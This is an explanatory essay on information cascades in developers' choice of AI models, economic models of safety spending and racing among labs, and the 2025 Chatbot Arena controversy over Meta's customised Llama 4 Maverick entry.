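# Herding in the choice of AI models and its effect on safety competition among labs

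## How an information cascade works when developers choose an AI model

A small number of companies, usually called labs, train their own large AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Many more people and firms are developers, who build software on a lab's model and so have to pick one. The models differ in capability, price, speed and safety, new ones keep appearing, and testing them all properly is expensive. So developers look at public rankings, download counts and what other developers use. Economists call it herding when people converge on one choice because others made it, for whatever reason.

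Herding matters for safety because labs compete for these buyers. A lab that tests a model for longer, holds it back, or adds safeguards (measures that limit misuse, such as a filter that blocks certain requests) can't be sure how buyers will respond. Caution may win customers, or at least lose few, if buyers judge models for themselves. But if they mostly copy one another, the response depends heavily on who chose first and what those buyers based their choice on.

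In an information cascade, each person rationally follows earlier choosers regardless of their own evidence, so later choices reveal nothing new. Banerjee developed the idea in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch developed it independently in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992).

### The model, step by step

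A developer needs a model for a customer-service tool and has narrowed the choice to A and B. One of them is better for this work, and at first she considers each equally likely to be the better one. She can run a small private test, perhaps on a few dozen old support tickets, that identifies the better model with probability p, where p is between one half and one. She can also see which model each earlier developer chose, but not their test results. All the developers want the same thing from a model, their tests are equally accurate and independent of one another, and they choose once each, in order. Anyone who finds the evidence exactly balanced tosses a coin.

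Let p be 0.6, and suppose A is better. The first developer has only her own test to go on, so she chooses A with probability 0.6. The second developer can work out her test result from her choice. If she chose A and his test also favours A, he chooses A. If his test favours B, the two results cancel and he tosses the coin. Both therefore choose A with probability 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.48. They both choose B with probability 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.28, and they choose differently with probability 0.24.

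If the first two developers both chose A, the third should put the odds at 12 to 7 for A, about 63 percent, because this sequence has probability 0.48 if A is better and 0.28 if B is. If her own test favours B, she multiplies those odds by two thirds, which gives 8 to 7. This still favours A, though only slightly, so she chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her test showed, so later developers learn nothing from her choice. The fourth developer is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every developer after that. If the first two developers chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

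A cascade usually starts early. The probability that none has begun is 24 percent after two developers, under 6 percent after four and under 0.1 percent after ten. In the long run, 63 percent of cascades settle on the better model and 37 percent on the worse one. A developer who relied only on her own test would choose the better model 60 percent of the time, so watching others improves her chances by only three percentage points. If the developers had published their test results, the majority of the first 101 results would have favoured the better model about 98 percent of the time.

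More accurate tests help. The long-run probability of a correct cascade is p(p + 1) / 2(1 − p + p²), which gives these figures:

| Accuracy of one private test | Correct cascade after two choosers | Wrong cascade after two | No cascade yet | Correct in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 28% | 24% | 63% |
| 75% | 66% | 16% | 19% | 81% |
| 90% | 86% | 6% | 9% | 94% |

Even so, a survey of the thirty years of work that followed, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), shows that at any level of accuracy, people who see only one another's choices get less than half the improvement they would get from seeing one another's evidence.

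Banerjee gives a starker case, with two restaurants. A hundred people know that restaurant A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one, and each also has an equally reliable private hint. Ninety-nine of the hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A happens to arrive first. The second person's hint cancels the first person's, so she relies on the 51 percent and goes to A. The third person learns nothing from her choice and also goes to A. All hundred end up in A, although the hints together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own hint, everyone after her would have gone to B. Banerjee calls the damage a "herd externality", because someone who copies gives up little herself but deprives everyone behind her of her evidence. A slightly better-known brand would be enough to tilt the odds to 51 to 49.

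### Why a long queue can turn quickly

A cascade of millions of choices may rest on only two tests. Suppose two developers have chosen A, and somebody then publishes an evaluation that favours B. If the next developer's own test also favours B, the odds before she reads the evaluation are 8 to 7 in favour of A. After reading it, she chooses B if the evaluation is right more than 8 times in 15, or just over 53 percent of the time. If her own test favours A, she still chooses A. The cascade is over because her choice depends on her own test again.

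An evaluation that is right 53 percent of the time is much weaker evidence than what one developer learns in an afternoon with her support tickets, but it can still break a cascade. The accuracy needed is the same after two million choices of A as after two, because every choice from the third onward added no information. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) prove more generally that public information weaker than a single private signal can break a cascade of any length.

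A cascade can reverse merely because people suspect that the better option has changed. In one published example, private tests are right 90 percent of the time, and after the hundredth choice there is a 10 percent chance that the better option is picked again at random. Since the same option may be picked again, the right answer changes with a probability of only 5 percent, yet the crowd reverses itself with a probability above 9 percent. If tests are right only 60 percent of the time, the chance of a new random pick has to exceed 24 percent before anyone goes back to testing. A chance that high seems plausible in a market where labs keep replacing their models.

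After a cascade breaks, developers go back to using their own tests for a while, and then a new cascade forms, possibly on the same wrong model. A steady supply of public evidence makes a correct cascade more likely. In the 1992 paper, when private tests are right 75 percent of the time, the probability of a correct cascade is 81 percent if no public information arrives, 86 percent if one item arrives on average per thousand choosers, and 98 percent if ten do.

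The claim that cascades are fragile assumes that people know how little information the queue contains, and many probably do not. Suppose a developer sees ten others in a row choose A and mistakes their choices for ten independent tests. She will switch to B only if her own test and a public evaluation both favor it, and the evaluation is right more than 97 percent of the time. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues reviews several models of this mistake, in which a herd gets harder to reverse the longer it lasts.

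### When tests cost money and a leaderboard comes first

The developer in the example tests for free, but real tests take engineers' time and computing budget. Even a tiny cost can stop everyone after the first developer from testing. Suppose the first developer has paid for a test and chosen A. If the second developer also paid for a test and it favoured A, he would choose A. If it favoured B, the evidence would be balanced and A would be as good a choice as B. He therefore does no worse by choosing A without testing, and he saves the money. Everyone after him reasons the same way, so the whole market follows one test, which is right 60 percent of the time.

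A public leaderboard, which ranks models by score or by people's votes, has a similar effect if it exists before anyone has chosen. If it ranks the better model first 61 percent of the time, it is slightly more accurate than a private test, so the first developer follows it whatever her own test shows, and so does everyone else. Developers late in the queue are then right 61 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent without the leaderboard. A mediocre ranking can therefore leave most developers worse off than no ranking, while one that was right 90 percent of the time would be a great improvement. A well-known firm that chooses first has the same effect as the leaderboard if others believe its tests are slightly better than theirs.

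In the basic model, the only thing that matters about earlier choices is the difference between how many buyers chose A and how many chose B. A running total such as a download count can therefore start a cascade by itself, even if buyers can't see the whole history. Experimenters have tested how people respond to such counters.

Several features of the AI market pull the other way:

- Some private tests are very informative. If now and then a developer's own evidence is close to conclusive, she will break with the crowd, and others will notice. In theory this is enough to rule out permanent wrong cascades, provided that the tests are free. Once they cost something, people stop running them.
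- A developer can split her spending. Someone who sends 70 percent of her requests to A and 30 percent to B shows much more of what she believes than someone who has to take one or the other.
- Needs differ. If they differ widely enough, every choice continues to depend partly on the chooser's own information and cascades do not form. The price is that a stranger's choice becomes harder to interpret, since A may simply have suited her.
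- Developers find out how a model performs once they use it, and they talk. Shared experience can dislodge a wrong cascade, though it has a blind spot: if A turns out fairly well, everyone may stay with A and never try B, which might have been twice as good.

The model shows only that buyers could converge on the worse product even if each of them chose sensibly. We need empirical evidence to know whether they do, and how much these features weaken cascades in practice.

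### Adding safety as a second quality

The options in the 1992 models differ in only one quality, but AI models differ in at least two that matter here: capability (how well a model does the work) and safety (how rarely it does harm or helps someone else do harm). Suppose developers care about both but test only capability. That would be natural, since an afternoon of testing gives a fair idea of capability, while dangerous failures are rare and may not appear for months.

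Each choice then reveals, at most, the result of a capability test. If the more capable model is no more likely to be the safer one, the odds that A is safer stay at 50-50 however many developers choose it. It is an easy mistake to assume that, because many developers have chosen A, at least one of them must have checked its safeguards.

If more capable models also tend to be safer, a model's popularity is still only weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose the more capable of two models is also the safer one in 60 percent of cases. If two developers choose model A, the probability that A is more capable rises from 50 to 63 percent, but the probability that it is safer rises only to about 53 percent. If more capable models instead tend to be less safe, because safeguards interfere with useful work, popularity is weak evidence that a model is less safe.

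Safety testing by a few developers may not help much, either. If a developer finds a flaw in A's safeguards but buys A anyway because it writes better code, other developers see only that she chose A. They learn of the flaw only if she publishes it or switches to another model.

As long as buyers learn only from one another's choices, a safer model attracts no extra customers, and a lab that releases later may lose the early buyers whose choices others follow. But cascades are fragile, and a credible public safety evaluation could disrupt one because earlier choices provide no evidence about safety to weigh against it. Whether it changed buyers' decisions would depend on how much capability they would give up for safety, which the cascade model does not address.

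### Telling a cascade from its look-alikes

Developers influence one another. *You probably use AI because your colleagues use AI* (Henley, 2026) reports a study at Microsoft of Copilot CLI, a coding assistant run from the command line. If at least a quarter of the colleagues who reviewed a developer's code had recently used it, the developer's odds of trying it afterwards were 54 percent higher. This looks like herding in the broad sense, but it does not establish a cascade, because the study does not show that anyone set aside contrary evidence of their own. The figure also concerns trying a tool rather than choosing between rival models, and people who review each other's code tend to share projects, managers and know-how.

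*Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2003) classifies the causes of convergence and treats cascades as one narrow case. Four other explanations for convergence come up often with AI models.

Network benefits are gains from using what others use. If most tutorials and plug-ins are made for A, and most experienced job applicants know it, a developer can be certain that B is the better model and still be right to use A. Conformity that comes from network benefits becomes harder to reverse with every new user, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, whereas a cascade stays fragile however many people join it. A modest but credible report in favour of B should therefore make developers reconsider if they were only copying others' beliefs, but not if they stay with A for the tools. In practice, network benefits and cascades often work together. In the cascade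 model, even a tiny network benefit settles the choice that the second developer would otherwise make by coin toss, and everyone follows the first.

Developers may also choose the same model because they respond to the same public signal. Thousands may read a leaderboard and pick the top model, regardless of what the others chose. Hirshleifer and Teoh call this "mere clustering" and do not count it as herding. Developers who follow the leaderboard switch when the scores change, and hiding usage figures would not affect them, whereas it would scatter the choices of those who copy others. The distinction is not sharp, because a score that developers trust more than their own tests leads them to disregard those tests, as a cascade does.

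Buyers can herd to protect their reputation with their bosses. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who ignore what they know and imitate other managers' investments to protect their standing in the labour market. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) attributes this to sharing the blame, because a manager looks better for the same result if others made the same decision. Similarly, a head of engineering might sign with the market leader because nobody will hold the popular choice against her. She should choose differently when no one is watching, so if the same engineers pay for model B at home but sign contracts for model A at work, reputation is the likelier reason for choosing A.

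A may also be popular because it is better. In that case, developers who test the models without seeing anyone else's choice should mostly pick A too, and groups that cannot observe one another should settle on the same model. In cascades where each developer's test is right 60 percent of the time, two isolated groups would settle on different models nearly half the time.

The most direct evidence of a cascade would be buyers' test records showing that some got better results from B but chose A because others had. Such records rarely become public, and market shares are a poor substitute. A sudden mass switch after minor news is consistent with a cascade, but it is equally consistent with informed buyers choosing between two nearly equal models when switching takes little money, time or risk.

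### Four questions to ask of any case

When buyers flock to a model, or away from one, the theory suggests asking:

1. What signal did buyers follow? It may have been a rank, a download total, an incident report, a colleague's habit, or a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models). How much information it held, and how easily a lab could influence it, sets a limit on how well the crowd could have chosen.
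2. Did they copy or judge? The evidence to look for is buyers overriding their own results, as opposed to buyers reading the same score, needing the same tools, covering themselves, or finding that the model worked.
3. Did the signal carry information about safety? If everyone upstream tested only capability, even a very large crowd is no evidence that a model is safe.
4. What did the lab stand to gain or lose by caution? This depends on how many buyers would leave during a delay or because of a safeguard, whether they would come back, and whether any of them could see what the caution had achieved.

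## Economic models of safety spending, racing and delay

In the cascade model, only the buyers make decisions. A and B are fixed, and one is better. To see how herding affects safety, we also need to know how labs behave when caution is expensive or delays a release. Economists have modelled this in several ways, but nearly always with buyers who don't copy one another.

### Racing for a single prize

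*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e measures its enmity towards rivals. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

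Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), or at full safety if µ/(en) is above 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams (n) and more enmity (e). It rises with µ, because when capability varies widely, cutting safety seldom changes who wins.

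If every team can see every capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up would choose a level just under 0.3 and win, because it prefers a 30 percent chance of success to a rival's win. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by e, up to a limit of 1.

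The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Situation | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Information is dangerous here because a cut in safety helps a team only when a rival is close. A team without information has to allow for every possible gap, including many that are too wide for a small cut to matter, while a team that sees a rival just behind it knows that the cut will matter. Seeing a wide gap lets the leader be more careful, but in the top row both teams were fully safe to begin with, so only the discovery of a close rival changes their behavior. The bottom row is a partial exception, since full information is safer than private knowledge when enmity is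 low and skill counts for little, although having no information is still the safest.

Taken literally, this would be an argument against public leaderboards, since they show each lab how close its rivals are. Later work makes that less clear, because *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that competitors may ease off if they learn that they are far apart, or compete harder if they learn that they are close.

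*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Holding back is harder to sustain if each firm can hide its progress for a while, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

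The two results conflict less than they seem to. Armstrong's teams decide once, so they can use information only to undercut each other. Firms that watch each other over time can also use it to check that the other has slowed down. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) has a similar result. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms can't monitor one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, with each waiting for the other to quit.

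Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave roughly as the racing models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money immediately, but built up a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers attribute unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not to a taste for risk alone. However, participants bore the risk of their own choices, whereas a lab's mistakes can hurt everyone.

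None of these race models includes customers. The closest link to them is the prize for winning, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the labs' haste that prize explains. In its model, three labs compete for commercial leadership, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. In the baseline scenario, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. If a common rule held them to the pace that is best for them jointly, the transition would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 percent. The gap between those two risks has two causes in the model, the contest for the prize and each lab's disregard for the danger it creates for the others. Removing the contest first closes over 90 percent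 of the gap. Averaged over both possible orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap and the disregard for other labs accounts for the rest.

These figures are not measurements, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. Herding would enter the model through that strength, which is how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. If buyers follow whoever arrives first, a month's lead is worth more, and a lab needs a better reason to give it up.

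### What client firms will pay for

Customers do appear in Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One lab sells access to its model to several client firms that compete with each other. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers for it, so the agency has a reason to want a safer model. The order of moves is as follows:

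1. The lab decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each client bargains separately with the lab over its fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The clients decide how much to produce, and prices adjust to demand.

A client's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / (k + (n + 1)^ρ)^β

Here n is the number of safety examples the lab trains on and k is the number the client adds. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, and b is the extra cost of accidents if nobody adds any safety training. The exponent β sets how quickly training reduces that extra cost. The exponent ρ, which is between 0 and 1, discounts the lab's examples because they fit the client's work less well than the client's own. If both exponents are one half, about 10,000 examples from the lab count for as much as 100 of the client's and reduce the extra cost to a tenth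 of b. If the client adds 300 of its own, the extra cost falls to a twentieth of b.

Clients spend more on safety than would maximise the combined profits of the lab and all its clients. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it produces more and takes sales from its competitors. Those sales raise its own profits, but its competitors' losses offset the gain. With five clients selling fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale of similarity from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that for every $7 a client gains by reducing its accident costs, its competitors lose $4, so combined profits rise by only $3.

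The lab has the opposite problem because its safety training helps every client, but it pays the full cost and recovers money only through fees negotiated after the training is done. If the lab and its clients have equal bargaining power, a flat subscription lets it recover half of what the training is worth to each client. If it charges by the token (the unit of text that models process), it recovers about 43 percent in the five-client example, because this also puts the client at a disadvantage against its competitors. The clients would be willing to pay for more safety if they acted together, but each one bargains alone.

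The shortfall is clearest when clients do some safety training of their own. If the lab does all of it, competition among clients can push the lab's spending above the level that is best for the industry, because the clients value safety for competitive reasons. Tsoy's benchmarks are also financial. Industry profit reflects injuries to the public only as far as they cost the firms money, so clients may spend more on safety than is best for industry profit and still not make their products safe enough for the public.

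Buyers in this model pay for safety even though no regulator requires it, because they bear the cost of accidents and know how much training reduces it. A developer who has tested only an AI model's capability lacks that knowledge and can't do the same. Tsoy also limits the analysis to everyday errors, such as toxic replies and bad advice, and leaves out catastrophes, which would hurt many people who aren't buyers.

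The main model has a single lab, so no client can leave for a rival. Tsoy sketches an extension with several labs, in which competition lowers fees but leaves safety spending unchanged, provided that switching labs is costly. In that version, clients pair up with labs before the labs choose their spending, so a lab still can't attract clients by being safer. Safety costs money in this model but takes no time, so the model can't be used to study delay.

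### Reputation and new entrants

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models another drawback of caution, that it makes room for newcomers. An established company and an entrant each have a stock of training data, and each chooses what share to label with the safest answers rather than the most useful ones. More safe labels make a model safer but less useful. A company suffers reputational damage if its model's safety violations exceed a limit, and the limit is stricter for the established company. The authors expect the public to notice more of a large company's violations because so many people use its model. Some regulation is also stricter for companies that train with a lot of computing power.

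An entrant that faced the same safety limit as the incumbent would need just as much data to match its performance. With a looser limit, the entrant needs much less. A finite amount is enough even against an incumbent with unlimited data, because more data can't recover the performance that the incumbent sacrifices for safety. Jagadeesan and colleagues use a published estimate of how language models improve with data. On that estimate, if the sacrifice made by an incumbent with unlimited data doubles, an entrant with no safety limit needs only about an eighth as much data to compete.

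This is good for competition and bad for safety. The authors call the result "a race to the bottom for safety" and see a dilemma for regulators, since watching the largest companies most closely makes it easier for less careful ones to enter. Their formulas suggest that equal scrutiny would remove the reward for carelessness but would also protect the incumbent, because the entrant needs more data as the two companies' limits move closer together. Halving the performance advantage that the entrant gets from its looser limit multiplies its data requirement by roughly eight, and by more once that advantage is small.

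The model assumes that all users choose the best-performing AI and that none of them cares about safety directly. The reputational limit is set outside the model, so the model can't explain why the public would punish a violation or how long it would remember one. It also leaves open whether the entrant survives. If the entrant grew, it would presumably attract the same scrutiny as the company it displaced.

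### What a delay costs when buyers copy

*The Implications of Pricing on Social Learning* (2019) models firms selling to buyers who learn from their predecessors' choices, but the firms choose prices, not levels of safety. Within AI governance, *Trust or Check* (2026) points out that formal work has usually treated a user's trust as a single decision to adopt or not. No published model seems to combine buyers who copy earlier buyers with a lab that has to decide how long to test.

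This example uses invented numbers. A lab has a finished model that would earn 10 a week. It is considering a four-week delay for safety tests, and a rival will launch on the day the lab had planned to. There is a 0.3 chance that buyers herd to the rival during the delay, in which case the lab earns nothing until they come back. The lab doesn't make up lost weeks later, and the tests themselves are free.

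| How buyers behave | Lost during the delay | Expected loss after the late launch | Expected cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| They judge independently | 4 × 10 = 40 | 0 | 40 |
| They may herd, and stay until 26 weeks after the late launch | 40 | 0.3 × 26 × 10 = 78 | 118 |
| They may herd, and reconsider six weeks after the rival's launch | 40 | 0.3 × 2 × 10 = 6 | 46 |

Delay hurts a lab most when herds last. The chance of herding is the same in the second and third rows, so the whole difference comes from how long buyers stay, and each extra week adds 3 to the expected cost. The cause of a herd therefore matters, because it affects how long the herd lasts. The late launch of a good model could be enough to break a pure cascade, so something else is probably keeping buyers in a herd that lasts half a year. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, point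 to the money that firms put into prompts, guardrails and workflows built around one model. Two models with equal benchmark scores may not be equally good for a developer who has spent months adapting to one of them.

When buyers are fickle, herding raises the loss from a delay only slightly, from 40 to 46, but it also rewards frequent releases. If each launch has the same 0.3 chance of attracting a rival's buyers, who are worth 10 a week and stay for six weeks, it brings in an extra 18 on average. A lab that launches every six weeks instead of every twelve makes about 4.3 more launches a year, which bring in an extra 78. That is as much as the lasting herd added to the loss from one delay. Labs are still under pressure to cut testing time, but the pressure comes from the release schedule instead of any one deadline, because a four-week test takes up a third of a twelve-week cycle and two-thirds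 of a six-week one.

Leads can be short. When the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in 2026, it scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a widely used index. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days later and took the top place. Some commentators suspect that American labs keep finished models in reserve for such moments, although no public evidence confirms it. Keeping a reserve could make caution easier, because a lab can test a model while holding it back. It could also lead the lab to end testing when a rival launches a model.

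The same episode suggests that the example may overstate the loss, since customers can switch to a rival only as fast as it can find the computing power to serve them. Within days of the release, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all.

How much a lab loses by delaying also depends on whether its rival waits. If both labs delay by four weeks, buyers cannot herd to the rival in the meantime, and those who still want a model may buy four weeks later, so most of the 40 would be postponed rather than lost. This is a small-scale example of Gan's finding that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds all labs.

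### When caution pays

Herding can hurt a lab that skips the tests as well as one that delays to run them. Suppose that skipping them risks an accident that would send all the lab's buyers to its rival. If the buyers stayed away for 26 weeks, the accident would cost the lab 260. With herds that last this long, the delay costs 118, so it pays if the tests reduce the chance of an accident by more than 118/260, or about 45 percentage points. Buyers who return quickly after a delay would probably also return quickly after an accident. If they returned after six weeks, the accident would cost only 60 and the delay 46, so the tests would have to reduce the chance of an accident by about 77 points.

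Few tests could meet either standard. The case for caution is stronger if no rival is about to launch. The delay then costs 40, and since an accident would cost 260, a test is worth running if it cuts the chance of one by just over 15 percentage points. The case is also stronger if buyers hold an accident against a lab for longer than a late launch, which seems plausible, though the models don't settle it. And if the rival rushes and has an accident, the herd may move to the lab that waited.

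These results depend on buyers seeing the accident and blaming the right lab. If they do so only half the time, every threshold doubles. A threshold of 15 points becomes 31, one of 45 becomes 91, and one of 77 becomes impossible to reach. There are several reasons to think buyers will often miss the accident or fail to blame the right lab.

Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that some accidents stay hidden, particularly at small labs. Users rarely investigate for themselves. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) describes a game in which users can base their trust on what commentators report about developers or regulators, but this helps only if somebody investigates. *Trust or Check* defines trust as reduced monitoring, and by that definition a popular and trusted model may be the one its users check least.

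People can also blame the wrong companies. When the travel agency's chatbot gives bad advice, customers are angry with the agency, and in Tsoy's main model the lab suffers no direct loss of reputation. The accident affects the lab only through the fees that clients will pay. Blaming all labs is just as damaging. If the public concludes from one lab's accident that AI in general is unsafe, careful labs lose customers along with the careless one and gain nothing from their caution.

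Buyers must also have a safer alternative and be able to afford to switch. The switching costs that make a late launch so expensive also protect a lab after an accident, because its clients can't easily leave. The accident must also be small enough for the market to survive. Customers can punish a lab for toxic replies or leaked data, but in the kind of catastrophe Gan models, every lab loses everything, so no market is left in which customers could switch to a safer lab.

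Even well-publicised failures may not give a seller enough reason to keep quality high. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2020) studies a seller who chooses between high and low quality each time a new buyer arrives. The buyer sees what all earlier buyers chose, but only a limited number of the seller's past actions. Pei had in mind markets such as malaria drugs and milk powder in developing countries, where mistrust persists even though an honest seller should be able to profit from a good reputation. Buyers in the model can learn so slowly that a good reputation is worth almost nothing to the seller, however patient the seller is, even though they don't get permanently stuck copying one another's mistakes. Showing buyers a few more of the seller's past actions doesn't solve the problem.

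An inspector can restore the seller's incentive to make good products by checking a small fraction of products and giving the good ones a certificate that a bad product can never get. Only current buyers need to notice the certificate, because later buyers learn from their choices, so copying works in the honest seller's favour. Announcing only which products failed doesn't restore the incentive. The equivalent for a lab would be evidence of safety that a careless lab couldn't produce. A record free of accidents isn't enough, because a careless lab can have one too, at least for a while.

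## Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 ranking, 2025

In the cascade model, a leaderboard can steer a whole market if buyers trust it slightly more than their own tests. The most influential ranking of AI models in early 2025 was Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models without knowing which is which. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. The computer scientist Reiter (2025) pointed out that a high rank was worth a lot of money, especially from investors. In April 2025, Meta took second place with a model it never released.

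### How votes become a score

In each "battle," a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Ranking models by average win rate would overrate those that had faced weak opponents, so the site at first used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates after every game. In December 2023 it was moving to the Bradley-Terry model, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2023) by LMSYS, which ran the site at the time. Bradley-Terry assigns each AI model a strength so that the strengths together best fit all the votes. If two models have strengths π₁ and π₂, the first wins with probability π₁ / (π₁ + π₂).

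The published score puts these strengths on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A model with a lead of d points therefore wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

According to the teaching site Brain Drip, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of battles, one with a 200-point lead about 76 percent, and one with a 400-point lead about 91 percent. Small leads mean very little, since by the same formula a model 50 points ahead wins 57 percent of the time and one 10 points ahead wins 51 percent.

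The site can rank two models without comparing them directly. If A beats B 64 percent of the time and B beats C 64 percent of the time, the formula implies that A would beat C 76 percent of the time. This works only if the models stay the same and the questions don't change much. LMSYS had been counting the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 as one model, but found that they scored 1201 and 1152, so it began to list such versions separately.

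### Meta's two versions of Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Maverick and Scout, on the first weekend of April 2025. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Meta advertised Maverick with an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. In the announcement, Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version it had released.

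Testers soon noticed that Maverick performed differently on the Arena than elsewhere, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported on 7 April. The experimental version fell from second place to fifth when the Arena applied "style control", a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers.

By the next day, the operators had published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), they wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The customized model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals' and often contained emoticons. The operators then added the public version of Maverick to the site. By 12 April it ranked 32nd, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according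 to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*.

Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that no rule specifically forbade customised versions. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. He blamed the models' uneven quality on outside services that were still getting them to run properly.

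The public model may have been better than 32nd place suggests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page reports that it ranked 15th of 101 models at release on an index that combines many benchmarks. On another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it scored slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that many developers used. The Arena placed the older Qwen 2.5 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The correction gave buyers a rank for the right model, but that rank still measured how much visitors liked its answers.

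### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Later the same month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed how much private testing labs had been doing on the site. The paper combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several authors worked at Cohere, a lab with its own models on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses that the project began when one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles.

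A lab could enter unreleased models under false names, see how they scored, and withdraw any it didn't want to publish. According to Singh and colleagues, Meta entered 27 such models between January and March 2025, and Google entered 10. Meta entered another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Reka, a small startup, entered one, and academic labs entered none.

Private testing may also explain why first place changed hands so quickly. A Gemini model from Google took the lead on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o overtook it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took first place a day later. Singh and colleagues think a lab is unlikely to take first place twice in a week unless it is testing several variants at once. The evidence is circumstantial, but it fits the incentive for frequent releases in the earlier example of delay, because if first place lasts only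 a few days, a lab gains by having another variant ready.

Labs also received different amounts of data from the site's visitors. OpenAI's models received about 20 percent of the data from battles and Google's about 19 percent, while 83 open-weight models from many developers shared about 30 percent. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 percent of battles, compared with 3.3 percent for a Reka model. A lab that served its model through its own interface saw every prompt sent to the model, while a lab whose model ran on someone else's servers often had to rely on public data or ask for a 20 percent sample.

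These prompts are useful for training because visitors repeat one another. About 7 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up none, 30 percent or 70 percent of the training mix. They tested the copies against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5 percent to 42.7 percent to 49.9 percent. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, so the Arena data improved the model's answers to Arena-style questions without adding to its general knowledge.

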